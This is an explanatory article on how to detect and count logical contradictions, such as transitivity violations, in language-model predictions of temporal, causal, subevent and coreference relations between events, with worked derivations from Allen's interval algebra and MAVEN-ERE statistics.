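# Transitivity violations in language model predictions of event relations, and how to measure them

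## Event relations and how language models are asked to predict them

In event relation extraction, a natural language processing task, a program identifies which events in a text came first, which caused others, and which were part of larger events. The results are used to build timelines of medical treatment, answer questions and forecast events. For years, researchers usually trained a fairly small neural network for this task on thousands of human-labelled examples. Since 2023, they have also used large language models such as GPT-4, often without training examples.

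A language model normally labels each pair of events separately, and the labels may contradict each other. For example, it may place a storm before a power cut, the power cut before an evacuation, and the evacuation before the storm. At least one of these labels must be wrong, whatever the article says. Researchers can therefore find contradictions without a human first supplying the right answers, and several research groups have counted them. It is harder to judge how much the counts are worth, because that depends a good deal on which combinations of labels are really contradictory and on how the researcher worded and presented the questions.

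### A story with four events

A short news item serves as an example. A storm crossed a valley on Monday. On Tuesday a damaged line failed and the town lost power for six hours. On Wednesday the clinic evacuated its patients, and a week later it reopened. The storm is event A, the power cut B, the evacuation C and the reopening D.

An event mention is a word or phrase that reports something happening, such as "evacuated" in the third sentence. Datasets usually mark the mentions in advance, so the model only has to predict the relations between them. *Improving Large Language Models in Event Relation Logical Prediction* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses the four types of relation that most of this research covers. Coreference means that two mentions refer to the same event. For example, a later sentence might call the storm "the gale". Temporal relations give the order of events, such as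 the storm coming before the power cut. Causal relations link a cause to its effect, as when the storm damage causes the power cut. A subevent is part of another event, as loading the ambulances is part of the evacuation.

Gold labels are the human annotations that researchers score predictions against. If the annotators put the storm before the power cut and the model answers "after", researchers count the answer as wrong.

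The converse of a relation is the same relation read in the other direction, so the converse of "before" is "after". A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C, it also holds from A to C. For example, if a storm came before a power cut and the power cut came before an evacuation, then the storm came before the evacuation. Transitivity is a special case of a composition rule, which states which relations between A and C are possible, given those between A and B and between B and C. If the storm came before the power cut, and the power cut contains the failure of a vaccine fridge, then the storm came before the fridge failed. Some composition rules exclude nothing. If we know only that the storm and the evacuation both came before the reopening, either could have come first. A triple is three events together with the labels of their three pairs, such as the storm,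 the power cut and the evacuation with the labels for A–B, B–C and A–C.

Now suppose a model labels all six pairs of the story like this: A before B, B before C, C before A, and each of A, B and C before D. Read "before" strictly, so that one event ends before the other starts. The answers about A, B and C then require

end of A < start of B < end of B < start of C < end of C < start of A < end of A.

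The storm would have to end before it ends. On the looser reading, where "before" compares only starting times, it would have to start before it starts. No placement of the three events on a time line makes all three labels true, so the labels are a violation, meaning a set of predicted labels that a valid rule excludes. The answers about D cause no contradiction. Four events form four triples, and only the triple without D is contradictory, but the violation rate depends on the choice of denominator.

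The contradiction alone is also not enough to identify which label is wrong, because reversing any one of the three would give a possible order. You have to read the text to see that C before A is the mistake here.

Two other failures, omissions and errors against gold, are easy to confuse with a violation. If the model had answered A before B and B before C but left the pair A–C blank, its labels would be consistent, but it would have omitted a relation that follows from them. If it had instead put the evacuation before the power cut and got everything else right, the label for B and C would be an error against gold, but there would be no violation because the order A, C, B, D is possible. Even a model that reversed all six labels would score zero without committing a violation.

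Wei, Gautam and Huang (2024), in *Are LLMs Good Annotators for Discourse-level Event Relation Extraction?*, read GPT-3.5's output on ten documents and found cases where it put one event before a second and the second before a third, but did not put the first before the third. Often it omitted the relation between the first and third events, and sometimes it reversed their order. Wei and colleagues treat both as a failure to learn transitivity. That is a fair criticism of coverage, but only the reversed order is a violation, because it contradicts the other two answers. An answer of "none" is harder to classify. It contradicts the other answers if it means that no relation holds, but it is only a missed inference if it means that the relation can't be determined from the text. Most datasets use one blank or one label for both meanings, so it is more cautious to count these cases as omissions.

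### MAVEN-ERE

Most datasets were small and covered a single relation type until Wang, Chen and colleagues released *MAVEN-ERE* (2022). It is the main dataset in which annotators marked all four relation types on the same documents. It covers 4,480 English Wikipedia articles, which average about 285 words, 11 sentences and 25 event mentions.

The counts for the four types are very uneven. There are 1,216,217 temporal relations, 57,992 causal ones and 15,841 subevent relations. For coreference, Wang and colleagues report 103,193 chains, where a chain collects all the mentions of one event. The articles contain only 112,276 mentions, so more than nine chains in ten must consist of a single mention and therefore contain no coreference.

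The temporal relations have six labels. BEFORE accounts for 1,042,709 relations (86%), CONTAINS for 152,702, SIMULTANEOUS for 9,937, OVERLAP for 9,850, BEGINS-ON for 639 and ENDS-ON for 380. The last two are for events that share a boundary point. There is no "after" label because "B after A" is recorded as "A BEFORE B". Some of the relations involve time expressions such as "1860" or "the early 17th century", which the annotators placed in time along with the events. The causal relations have two labels. CAUSE (10,617 relations) means that the later event is inevitable given the earlier one, and PRECONDITION (47,375) means that the later event would not have happened without the earlier one.

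How the temporal labels were made matters for any study of contradictions, because people who label every pair of events can contradict themselves too. Labeling every pair is also slow. When Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, assigned a relation to every pair of events in 360 short narratives, 32 of the finished annotations were impossible to satisfy. Wang and colleagues instead had annotators sort the beginnings and endings of events along a timeline, and a program worked out the label of each pair from those positions. These labels cannot form a cycle because they all come from the order of points on a line.

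The labels are only largely consistent by construction, because a single line was often not enough. Where the article leaves an order unclear, typically around opinions, intentions and hypotheses, annotators could open a separate sub-timeline. Events on different lines have no temporal relation in the dataset, but one event may sit on several lines. If the storm and the power cut share one line, and the power cut and the evacuation share another, the gold labels put the storm before the power cut and the power cut before the evacuation, but give no relation between the storm and the evacuation. In principle, two lines could also order the same two events differently, although an expert checked and revised each article after the first annotator. Consistent labels can also be wrong. When Wang and colleagues had 100 articles annotated twice, the agreement was 67.8% by Cohen's kappa, a measure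 that discounts agreement by chance, which is decent for this task but some way from full agreement.

Wang and colleagues applied a list of composition rules and found that 88.8% of the temporal relations and 23.9% of the causal ones follow from other relations in the same article. Long timelines almost automatically produce a high temporal share. *n* events in strict sequence form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the relation for every pair follows from others except for the *n* − 1 pairs of direct neighbours, so the derivable share is 1 − 2/*n*. That is half for the four events of the story (A–C, B–D and A–D follow from the rest) and 92% for 25 events. The causal figure is lower because causal links are much sparser. It also partly reflects the annotation procedure, in which annotators skipped causal labels that followed from others and a program filled them in afterwards.

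The same density creates many chances for a model's labels to contradict each other. When every pair of *n* events is labelled, each label belongs to *n* − 2 triples. A wrong label can therefore contradict others in two triples in the four-event story, and in 23 in an article with 25 events.

### Ways of asking

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, based on the input and the tokens it has already generated. Its ability to avoid a contradiction therefore depends partly on whether this text includes its earlier answers. Prompting methods differ greatly in whether they include them.

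The oldest method is to ask about one pair of events at a time. In *Zero-shot Temporal Relation Extraction with ChatGPT*, Yuan, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) gave ChatGPT a document with the events marked and a list of labels, and asked for the temporal relation between two of the events. In another version, they first asked whether the two mentions referred to the same event, then went through the labels with yes-or-no questions. ChatGPT then had its earlier answers about that pair in the conversation, but none about other pairs. With three events A, B and C, the question about C and A therefore comes without the answers for A–B and B–C, so the model cannot detect that its answers form a circle. It can avoid one only by reading the text correctly, or by making errors that are consistent with each other.

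Chen and colleagues also query the model about one pair of events at a time, but they request one label for each of the four relation types in a single answer, so the labels for one pair can contradict each other. For example, ChatGPT labelled a fire and a collapse as "simultaneous" and also labelled the fire as the cause of the collapse. Their rules exclude this combination because a cause has to start before its effect. Such a conflict involves only two events, so it differs from a transitivity violation, which involves three, even if both are counted in the same statistics.

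In event ranking, the researcher names one event and one relation and asks for all the events that fit, such as everything that happened before the evacuation. The model can check the items within one list against each other, but it produces the list for the next event in response to a separate question. Yuan and colleagues used this format to test converses. If ChatGPT listed event 6 among the events before event 1, then it should also list event 1 among the events after event 6. Several times it did not. In some cases event 1 appeared in no list for event 6, which is an omission. In others it appeared in a wrong list, such as the list of simultaneous events, which is a violation. In one of their examples, ChatGPT had just placed a drop in profits before some applause. Asked what came after the drop, it replied that the document did not specify this. The follow-up question does not repeat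 the document, so the earlier answer was evidently still in the conversation when ChatGPT failed to use it.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) shortened this procedure in *Large Language Model-Based Event Relation Extraction with Rationales*. Their fine-tuned model takes one event and returns all related events, under all the labels of a relation type, in one answer, so the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of events instead of its square. Hu and colleagues argue that the format also helps the model avoid giving one pair several conflicting labels. That seems right within one answer, but the format does not require the separate answers about the storm and the evacuation to be consistent with each other.

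Wei and colleagues mainly used a sentence-by-sentence format, which they call iterative prediction. The model receives the first sentence and lists its event relations. The program writes these into the text next to the events, adds the next sentence and prompts the model again, repeating this until the text ends. Each relation type gets a separate pass. When the model reaches the evacuation, for example, the text already includes the note that the storm came before the power cut. The model has all its earlier answers of that type in its input but cannot revise them, so an early mistake stays in the text and later answers must either fit it or contradict it.

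In bulk prediction, the researcher asks for all the relations at once. Wei and colleagues asked one question per relation type, and the model wrote a single long list. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Eirew, Bar and Dagan (2025) had GPT-4o label all the temporal relations in a news summary in one call. In a second version, GPT-4o first wrote out the sequence of events in prose. When a document had very many pairs, they split the pairs into groups of up to 200 and used a separate call for each group. On summaries with 15 to 18 events, the single call produced an average of 10 contradictions per document, or 7 with the prose timeline first, compared with 29 when GPT-4o was asked about each pair separately. Some of that gap may come from the wording, since the pairwise version used Yuan and colleagues' series of yes-or-no questions, but one would expect a gap in this direction if earlier answers help the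 model stay consistent.

The strictest way to ask for every relation at once is to request the full matrix. Sakhawat and colleagues had models fill in a grid with one row and one column per event, using 13 symbols for the possible relations between two time intervals. For the story, the grid has four rows of four symbols, with dashes on the diagonal. Every pair appears twice, once in each direction, which allows a converse test. If the cell for A and B is "before", the cell for B and A must be "after". Sakhawat and colleagues describe the two cells as independent readings of the pair, but this overstates their independence, since the model writes the second cell with the first already in its output and could simply invert it.

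If a row in the grid has one symbol too many, it no longer lines up with the columns, and the strict parser discards it. Under that parser, the four models that could use the format at all filled only 34.5% to 60.0% of the cells they were scored on. A cell may therefore look omitted when the model did write an answer but put the wrong number of symbols in the row.

The formats also differ greatly in cost. The table is based on an article with 25 event mentions and 11 sentences, close to the MAVEN-ERE average, and excludes time expressions. The costs are Wei and colleagues' estimates for running GPT-3.5 once over the 857 articles of the MAVEN-ERE test set.

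| Way of asking | What one question covers | Questions per article | Own earlier answers in the input | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair at a time | one pair, one relation type | 1,200 | none about other pairs | $30,000 |
| Event ranking | one event, one label | 250 | the current list only | $3,500 |
| Sentence by sentence | one new sentence, one relation type | 44 | all those of the same type | $300 |
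| Bulk | the whole article, one relation type | 4 | the list so far | none given |
| Full matrix | the whole article, temporal relations only | 1 | the grid so far | none given |

Pairwise questioning is expensive because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of events, and every question includes the whole article and a worked example. Wei and colleagues estimate that it would take 3,600 hours, compared with 48 for the sentence-by-sentence format. They never ran the pairwise version on GPT-3.5, so the $30,000 is a forecast. Their forecast for the cheaper format was close to the actual cost of about $1,650 for five runs over the test set, or $330 each.

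Those prices are from late 2023. Eirew and colleagues paid $0.70 per document for pairwise questions to GPT-4o and $0.03 for the single call. In October 2026 Sakhawat and colleagues ran all 360 narratives through five models for $8.84 in total, about half a cent per grid. Cost is no longer much of a reason to avoid any of these formats on a dataset of moderate size, but it affected how earlier studies were run. Wei and colleagues chose the sentence-by-sentence format for their full test largely because event ranking, which did slightly better in their trial with GPT-3.5, would have cost more than ten times as much. Their main GPT-3.5 results therefore come from prompts that included the model's own earlier answers.

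## Which temporal relations chain, and how to derive the rules

To count violations, a researcher has to know which combinations of labels are impossible. For temporal labels, the researcher can derive these using < and = rather than collect them from examples, because every event has a start and an end, and a temporal label describes how the starts and ends of two events compare. The derivation is worth doing by hand, because at least one published list of rules contains a mistake, and so do some human annotations.

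### Thirteen ways to place two events

Allen (1983), in *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals*, listed every way two time intervals can lie relative to each other. Allen wanted programs to reason about events that have no dates, since most of what people know about time is relative.

A⁻ is the moment event A starts, and A⁺ is the moment it ends. Every event takes some time, so A⁻ < A⁺. The last column of the table gives the closest MAVEN-ERE label under Chen and colleagues' definitions.

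| Relation of A to B | Endpoints | Converse | MAVEN-ERE label |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | A⁺ < B⁻ | after | BEFORE |
| meets | A⁺ = B⁻ | met by | ENDS-ON |
| overlaps | A⁻ < B⁻ < A⁺ < B⁺ | overlapped by | OVERLAP |
| contains | A⁻ < B⁻ and B⁺ < A⁺ | during | CONTAINS |
| starts | A⁻ = B⁻ and A⁺ < B⁺ | started by | BEGINS-ON |
| finishes | B⁻ < A⁻ and A⁺ = B⁺ | finished by | none of its own |
| equals | A⁻ = B⁻ and A⁺ = B⁺ | equals | SIMULTANEOUS |

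Six relations, their six converses and "equals" make thirteen, and no others are possible. Event B divides the time line into five places: before B, the moment B starts, during B, the moment B ends, and after B. Event A must end later than it starts. It can start in one place and end in a later one in ten ways, and it can start and end in the same place in three ways (before B, during B or after B). Exactly one of the thirteen relations therefore holds between any two events.

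In MAVEN-ERE, ENDS-ON means that A ends when B starts, not that the two events end together. BEGINS-ON means that the events start together and end at different times, so it covers both "starts" and "started by". Events that end together but start at different times have no dedicated label, and CONTAINS is probably the best fit.

Allen was uneasy about exact endpoints. If a lamp is off and then on, and both intervals include the instant of switching, the lamp is both on and off at that instant. So Allen treated intervals as basic and used endpoints only as a convenient way to describe them. The thirteen relations are the same whether intervals or endpoints are basic, so the choice makes no difference when finding contradictions.

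### Deriving compositions

Take the storm A, the power cut B and the evacuation C, with A before B and B before C. Writing out the endpoints gives

A⁺ < B⁻ < B⁺ < C⁻.

The outer two comparisons come from the labels, and the middle one holds because the power cut took time. Together they give A⁺ < C⁻, which is the definition of "A before C", so "before" is transitive.

"Contains" is transitive too. If A contains B and B contains C, then A⁻ < B⁻ < C⁻ and C⁺ < B⁺ < A⁺, so A starts before C and ends after it.

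"Overlaps" is not transitive. Suppose A overlaps B and B overlaps C. A starts before B, which starts before C, so A⁻ < C⁻. In the same way, A⁺ < B⁺ < C⁺. The end of A and the start of C both fall during B, but the labels don't determine their order. If A ends before C starts, A is before C. If the two points coincide, A meets C, and if C starts first, A overlaps C. Composing "overlaps" with "overlaps" therefore allows three relations between A and C, and predicting any of the other ten is a violation.

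People get the rule for "meets" wrong more easily. If A meets B and B meets C, then A⁺ = B⁻ < B⁺ = C⁻. B lies between the end of A and the start of C, so A is before C and cannot meet it.

Now suppose the storm contains a lightning strike and the strike came before the power cut. The storm started before the power cut, but may have ended at any point relative to the cut. "Contains" followed by "before" therefore leaves five possible relations: before, meets, overlaps, finished by and contains. The opposite order leaves only one. If A is before B and B contains C, then A⁺ < B⁻ < C⁻, so A is before C.

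These results depend on how a dataset defines its labels. Under the looser definition, where "before" compares only starting times, "A contains B" and "B before C" do imply "A before C", since the starting times satisfy A⁻ < B⁻ < C⁻. A researcher who borrows a list of rules therefore needs to check it against the definitions in the dataset's annotation guidelines.

There are 13 × 13 = 169 compositions of this kind. Sakhawat and colleagues computed all of them with a program that tried every arrangement of three intervals with whole-number endpoints. In 97 cases, only one relation is possible between A and C. Three compositions exclude nothing: "before" with "after", "after" with "before", and "during" with "contains". The remaining 69 allow more than one relation, but not all 13.

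### Testing a whole set of labels

Composition rules cover three events at a time. Working directly with the events' endpoints is an easier way to check whether a whole set of labels is satisfiable.

Event D in the news story is the reopening of the clinic. Suppose a model labels four of the six event pairs and leaves A–C and B–D blank.

- A meets B, so A⁺ = B⁻.
- B overlaps C, so B⁻ < C⁻ < B⁺ < C⁺.
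- C before D, so C⁺ < D⁻.
- A contains D, so A⁻ < D⁻ and D⁺ < A⁺.

Add that each event starts before it ends. Then merge the points that have to be equal. Here A⁺ and B⁻ become a single point, P. Finally, draw an arrow from the earlier to the later point for every < and look for a way to follow the arrows back to where you started. In this case there is one:

P < C⁻ < C⁺ < D⁻ < D⁺ < P.

P would have to come before itself, so no time line makes all four labels true. If the model had answered "A before D" instead, the last step would no longer apply, and all four labels would be true on a time line with the points in the order A⁻, P, C⁻, B⁺, C⁺, D⁻, D⁺.

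The test is exact. If there is no cycle, the points can be sorted so that every arrow runs forwards, and the sorted list shows that the labels are satisfiable. Some label sets also produce comparisons of the form ≤, for instance when "before" includes "meets". A cycle that contains at least one strict < is a contradiction, while a cycle made only of ≤ just forces its points to coincide. The test is very fast, since *n* events have only 2*n* endpoints.

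### Why checking triples can miss contradictions

Many studies check triples instead, which is simpler to program. In the example above, this misses the contradiction. Each of the four triples includes either A–C or B–D, which are both blank, so no triple has three labels to check. The endpoint test still works when pairs are blank, because a blank pair adds no constraint.

If every pair has one of Allen's thirteen labels, the two methods agree on whether there is a contradiction. The labels then fix the order of any two endpoints, including two that are two steps apart on a contradictory cycle of four or more endpoints. Whatever their order, it closes a shorter contradictory cycle. Repeating this eventually gives a contradictory cycle of at most three endpoints, which belong to at most three events, so some triple of events must be in violation.

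A researcher with incomplete labels can also compute the closure before checking triples. In the example, A meets B and B overlaps C, so A⁺ = B⁻ < C⁻ and A is before C. Because C is before D, A must also be before D, which contradicts the model's answer that A contains D. Allen's algorithm computes the closure by keeping a set of possible relations for every pair. Whenever one set shrinks, it uses the compositions to shrink others. If a set becomes empty, the labels are contradictory.

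### Labels that leave a choice

Allen allowed sets of relations because people often don't know exactly which relation holds between two events. Vilain, Kautz and van Beek, in *Constraint Propagation Algorithms for Temporal Reasoning*, give the example of a man who started his newspaper before breakfast and finished it before his last sip of coffee. He may have finished the paper before he started the coffee, at that moment, or later, so the reading was before, met or overlapped the coffee. Allen's thirteen relations form 2¹³ = 8,192 such sets.

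This example is easy to handle because we know that the reading started before the coffee and ended before it, so the test can include those two comparisons and leave the rest open. A label such as "before or after" is much harder. If two surgeons share one operating theatre, their operations cannot overlap, but we may not know which came first. Either A⁺ < B⁻ or B⁺ < A⁻, and no single list of endpoint comparisons can express that. A program has to pick one option and check whether it is consistent with the other relations, and 30 such pairs give over a billion combinations of choices.

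Vilain and colleagues proved that deciding whether any time line fits a set of temporal labels is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a famous problem in logic. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "P or Q or not-R". The proof turns such a list into a set of temporal labels. One event marks the middle of the time line. Each statement, such as P or not-P, has its own event, which must lie before the middle (false) or after it (true), and the labels put P and not-P on opposite sides. For each clause, further labels allow at most two of its three statements on the false side, so at least one must be true. A time line that fits all the labels therefore exists exactly when the clauses can all be true together.

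Checking labels with arbitrary choices is therefore NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Allen's algorithm is fast and reports only real contradictions, but it can miss some when labels leave choices. Nebel and Bürckert (1995), in *Reasoning about Temporal Relations*, identified a large family of sets for which this kind of algorithm finds every contradiction.

A language model that gives one of Allen's relations for each pair of events never produces a hard case. BEGINS-ON leaves open which event ends first, but it is also easy. It means that the two events start together and end at different times, and Vilain and colleagues showed that the problem stays polynomial when "differs from" is allowed. The search becomes hard again only in repair, when a program has to decide which labels to change.

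### "Vague" and "no relation"

Most datasets have a label for pairs whose order is unclear. If both events happened, one of the thirteen relations holds between them, so the label must mean either that the relation can't be determined from the text or that one of the events, such as a planned evacuation, may never have happened.

No other relation can be derived from a "vague" label. If the storm came before the power cut, and the relation between the power cut and the evacuation is "vague", all thirteen relations between the storm and the evacuation remain possible. In a story with four events, one vague label leaves two of the four triples unchecked, and a model that labels every pair "vague" has no measured violations.

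Labeling a pair "vague" also loses partial knowledge. Suppose the storm came before the newspaper reading, and the reading was before, met or overlapped the coffee. In all three cases, the storm came before the coffee. But an annotator who has to pick a single label might well label the reading and the coffee "vague", and the conclusion would then no longer follow from the labels.

In the version of MAVEN-ERE that Chen and colleagues use, the label NO_TEMPORAL covers both pairs whose order is unclear and pairs whose order is clear but which are asked about in the reverse direction. This happens because they ask about each pair in both directions but have no "after" label, so if A is BEFORE B, the correct answer for B and A is NO_TEMPORAL. A program that checks for contradictions should treat the label as a blank in both cases.

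### Checking a published list of rules

Chen and colleagues list 39 rules for three events. Of these, 21 involve only temporal relations, and Wang and colleagues used the same 21 to count how many MAVEN-ERE relations follow from others. The six temporal labels form 36 ordered pairs. Comparing the events' endpoints leaves one possible label for 24 of these pairs and more than one for the other 12.

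The list correctly states 20 of the 24 definite rules. It also gives a definite rule for one combination that allows more than one relation. Chen and colleagues also wrote each rule out in English for use in prompts, and some of these sentences contradict the list. The table shows all the problems.

| Labels for A–B, then B–C | What the endpoints allow for A–C | Rule in the list | Wording for prompts |
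|---|---|---|---|
| BEGINS-ON, BEGINS-ON | BEGINS-ON or SIMULTANEOUS | BEGINS-ON | BEGINS-ON |
| ENDS-ON, ENDS-ON | BEFORE | none | none |
| ENDS-ON, BEFORE | BEFORE | none | none |
| ENDS-ON, OVERLAP | BEFORE | none | none |
| OVERLAP, ENDS-ON | BEFORE | none | none |
| OVERLAP, SIMULTANEOUS | OVERLAP | OVERLAP | BEFORE |
| SIMULTANEOUS, then any label except CONTAINS | that same label | that same label | CONTAINS |

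The rule for BEGINS-ON fails because "different" does not chain. If A and B start together, and B and C start together, then A and C start together. But if A ends at a different time from B, and B at a different time from C, then A and C may still end at the same time. For example, a power cut lasts from nine until three. An alarm goes off at nine and stops ten minutes later. A vaccine fridge is without power from nine until three. The correct labels are:

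- power cut BEGINS-ON alarm
- alarm BEGINS-ON fridge failure
- power cut SIMULTANEOUS fridge failure

All three are true, but the rule allows only BEGINS-ON for the last pair. A program that used the rule to check labels would report a false violation, and one that used it to correct them would replace a correct label with a wrong one.

You can also see the problem from symmetry. Chen and colleagues treat BEGINS-ON as symmetric, so if A BEGINS-ON B, then B BEGINS-ON A. If the relation were also transitive, then A BEGINS-ON A, and A would have to end at a different time from itself.

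The rule is wrong under the definition that Chen and colleagues give, but it would hold under two others. If BEGINS-ON meant Allen's "starts", where the first event always ends first, it would be transitive but could not be symmetric. If it meant only that the events start together, regardless of when they end, it would also be transitive, but every SIMULTANEOUS pair would also be a BEGINS-ON pair.

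Two BEGINS-ON labels do imply that A and C start together. Sousa, Campos and Jorge (2026), in *Looking for the Bottleneck in Fine-grained Temporal Relation Classification*, make a similar point about "starts". If *x* starts *y* and *x* starts *z*, no single relation between *y* and *z* follows, but they must have the same starting point. Sousa and colleagues train a small language model to compare endpoints and assemble the relation from its answers, partly because comparing endpoints preserves more of these conclusions. Endpoints are useful for checking predictions for the same reason. An endpoint test would accept SIMULTANEOUS for the power cut and the fridge failure but reject BEFORE.

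The missing rules cause the opposite error, which is that real contradictions go undetected. If a model answers that A ENDS-ON B, B ENDS-ON C and A ENDS-ON C, its labels contradict each other, but the list has no rule to catch this. The list also misses contradictions among the 12 combinations that allow more than one label. For example, if A overlaps B and B overlaps C, then A cannot contain C, but no rule excludes it because each of the 21 temporal rules gives exactly one label.

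The faulty rule hardly matters in the gold labels of MAVEN-ERE, where BEGINS-ON and ENDS-ON together make up about one relation in 1,200. But a model may use these relations far more often than the annotators did, and the rule could then add a noticeable number of false violations. It does not affect the inconsistency rates that Chen and colleagues report, because those come from a separate set of rules about two events.

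Chen and colleagues ran the three-event rules through a logic program to generate 6,776 training questions, each with a chain of two to five relations. There are 39 questions with two relations, one for each rule, so one of them presumably has the wrong answer for BEGINS-ON. The same mistake can occur in longer chains. For BEGINS-ON, BEGINS-ON and SIMULTANEOUS in a row, the rules give BEGINS-ON, although SIMULTANEOUS is also possible. Other chains still give the right answer. If A is before B, and B, C and D all start together, A is before D regardless of when B, C and D end.

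The errors in the English wording look more serious. For OVERLAP followed by SIMULTANEOUS, the conclusion should be that A overlaps C, because B and C occupy the same time, but the wording has A happening before C. A single sentence covers all six rules for SIMULTANEOUS followed by a temporal label, and its conclusion is always that A contains C, which is right for only one of them. Counting the BEGINS-ON rule, the wording is wrong for seven of the 21 temporal rules. A model that followed it would produce contradictions it might otherwise have avoided.

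### When human annotators break the rules

Gold labels are sometimes unsatisfiable, so a violation does not always come from the model. The 32 unsatisfiable annotations in the corpus of Sakhawat and colleagues contain 640 violating triples, all of the same form. The annotators wrote that A meets B, B meets C and A meets C, although the first two relations imply that A is before C.

This looks like one misunderstanding applied many times, which Sakhawat and colleagues describe as treating "meets" as transitive. For example, a man wakes up, gets dressed, eats breakfast and leaves the house, with no pause between events. An annotator may feel that "meets" describes the whole sequence, but only the three neighbouring pairs meet. If the annotator labels the other three pairs "meets" as well, those three wrong labels turn all four triples into violations. Longer sequences produce more violations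 per wrong label. Across the corpus, 291 impossible labels account for the 640 triples.

The violations make up only 0.06% of all triples, but they affect 9% of the narratives. They also distort the scoring, because Sakhawat and colleagues left the gold labels unchanged, so a model loses a point for giving the logically necessary answer, "before". Models rarely repeated the annotators' impossible label, and the highest rate for any model was 8.6% of cases.

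One remedy is to merge "meets" into "before", so that "before" only requires that A ends no later than B starts. All 640 triples then become "before, before, before", which is consistent. When Sakhawat and colleagues tried this as a check, the ranking of the models stayed the same. A cycle of these labels is still a contradiction, because every event starts strictly before it ends. But the merger loses some detail. Sousa and colleagues excluded datasets with coarse labels from their training data because "before" may include cases of "meets", and a program that translates those into A⁺ < B⁻ gets the endpoints wrong.

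## Rules for coreference and subevents, and rules that link relation types

The order of endpoints determines which temporal labels can hold together, but it doesn't determine whether two events are the same or whether one is part of the other. A storm and a football match may start and end at the same moments and still be two events, and a match played during a storm is not part of the storm. The rules for coreference and subevents come from what "the same event" and "part of" mean, so some of them are easier to dispute than the temporal rules.

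### Coreference as grouping

Two mentions corefer when they refer to the same event, so coreference is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Every mention corefers with itself. If "the storm" corefers with "the gale", then "the gale" corefers with "the storm", and if "the gale" also corefers with "the tempest", then so does "the storm". Coreference therefore splits the mentions into separate clusters. Two clusters can't share a mention, because transitivity would link all their members through it and make them one cluster.

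Yes/no answers about pairs of mentions may not fit any grouping of the mentions into clusters. Three mentions form three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of answers. Three noes give three clusters, one yes gives a cluster of two and a single mention, and three yeses give one cluster. The other three sets have two yeses and one no, and they fit no grouping. For example, a model might answer that the storm is the gale and the gale is the tempest, but the storm is not the tempest. With four mentions, only 15 of the 64 possible sets are consistent.

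Most systems never report such violations. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), which is about finding database records that describe the same thing, explains how to use transitivity to ask the model fewer questions. Once the model has matched record 1 to record 2 and record 2 to record 3, a program can infer that records 1 and 3 match without asking. The model therefore never gives a third answer that could contradict the first two.

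Other systems classify the third pair and then override the result. *Enforcing Transitivity in Coreference Resolution* (Finkel and Manning, 2008) describes older programs that did this. If the classifier linked "John Smith" to "Smith" and "Smith" to "Jane Smith", the program put John Smith and Jane Smith in one cluster, regardless of the classifier's prediction for that pair.

Clustering of this kind removes the violations but can add errors. Suppose an article mentions the storm five times and the evacuation four times, and a model judges every pair correctly except one, where it links a storm mention to an evacuation mention. This error causes seven violations, one for each of the other mentions. Merging all linked mentions removes the violations but increases the number of wrong pairs from one to 20.

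Counting violations therefore requires the model's raw answers. Pauk and Pacheco (2025), in *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction*, counted them for two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On biomedical texts, with five worked examples in each prompt, Mistral's answers contained 29,808 violations when the questions were true-or-false and 72,303 when they were multiple choice. A score computed after clustering would have shown none of these violations. The counts are totals, given without the number of triples needed to compute a rate, and the mentions refer to entities, not events.

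### When "the same" means "partly the same"

Hovy, Mitamura and colleagues (2013), in *Events are Not Simple*, argue that two mentions often refer to partly the same event. One of their examples is a news report in which one Kurdish group attacks another, killing some fighters and wounding others. They treat the killing and the wounding as intrinsic parts of the attack, so each partially corefers with it. Someone who has to answer yes or no might reasonably say that the killing and the wounding each corefer with the attack but not with each other. These answers violate transitivity, although each is defensible by itself.

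A word's meaning can also change between questions. Hovy and colleagues distinguish a wide reading of "bombing", which covers the whole operation, from a narrow one, which covers only the explosion. A model might use the wide reading to match "attack" with "bombing" and the narrow one to match "bombing" with "blast", then correctly deny that the attack was the blast. In longer chains, the meaning can shift further. Asking about one pair at a time probably makes this worse, since the model can use a different reading of the middle word in each question.

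Human annotation has the same problem. *Cross-document Event Identity via Dense Annotation* (2021), which allows for partial identity, uses the term "non-transitive event triplet" for three events where two of the pairs are marked coreferent and the third is not.

None of this refutes the rule for strict identity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim took an event to be an object's having a property at a time. On this view, two events are identical only if they have the same object, property and time. Each of these equalities is transitive, so event identity is too. Partial identity is more like overlap, which is not transitive.

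Hovy and colleagues also keep full coreference strict. They label partial cases separately, using "subevent" for a killing that is part of an attack and "member" for one of three parties someone attended last month. This makes the definitions clearer, but annotators still disagreed considerably. Kappa was 0.62 for full coreference, 0.47 for subevents and 0.21 for members, although the last figure is based on few cases.

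A coreference violation therefore shows that the answers can't all be true if each mention has the same meaning in every answer. The middle mention may have two readings, which is a reason to check for this before blaming the model's reasoning.

### Why cluster scores can flatter a model that links nothing

A model that never answers "yes" never violates transitivity, and it can still get an excellent score on some coreference measures. When Wei and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 one, two or five short worked examples, its coreference answers scored 0 on MUC and 95.8 on B-cubed. Both are F1 scores, which combine precision (how much of what the model predicted is right) with recall (how much of the gold annotation it found).

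MUC counts links. A gold cluster of *k* mentions needs *k* − 1 links, and recall is the share of these links that remain in the model's clusters. Precision is the same calculation with the two sets of clusters swapped. Clusters of one mention need no links, so they add nothing to either score. A model that links nothing scores 0.

B-cubed averages over mentions. A mention's precision is the share of its predicted cluster that really belongs with it, and its recall is the share of its gold cluster that the model put with it. If the model links nothing, every mention is alone in its predicted cluster, so precision is 100%. A mention from a gold cluster of *k* has a recall of 1/*k*, so the recalls in each gold cluster add up to exactly 1. Average recall is then the number of clusters divided by the number of mentions. The MAVEN-ERE test set has 18,908 clusters and 20,557 mentions, which gives

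recall = 18,908 / 20,557 = 92.0%

F1 = 2 × 100 × 92.0 / (100 + 92.0) = 95.8%.

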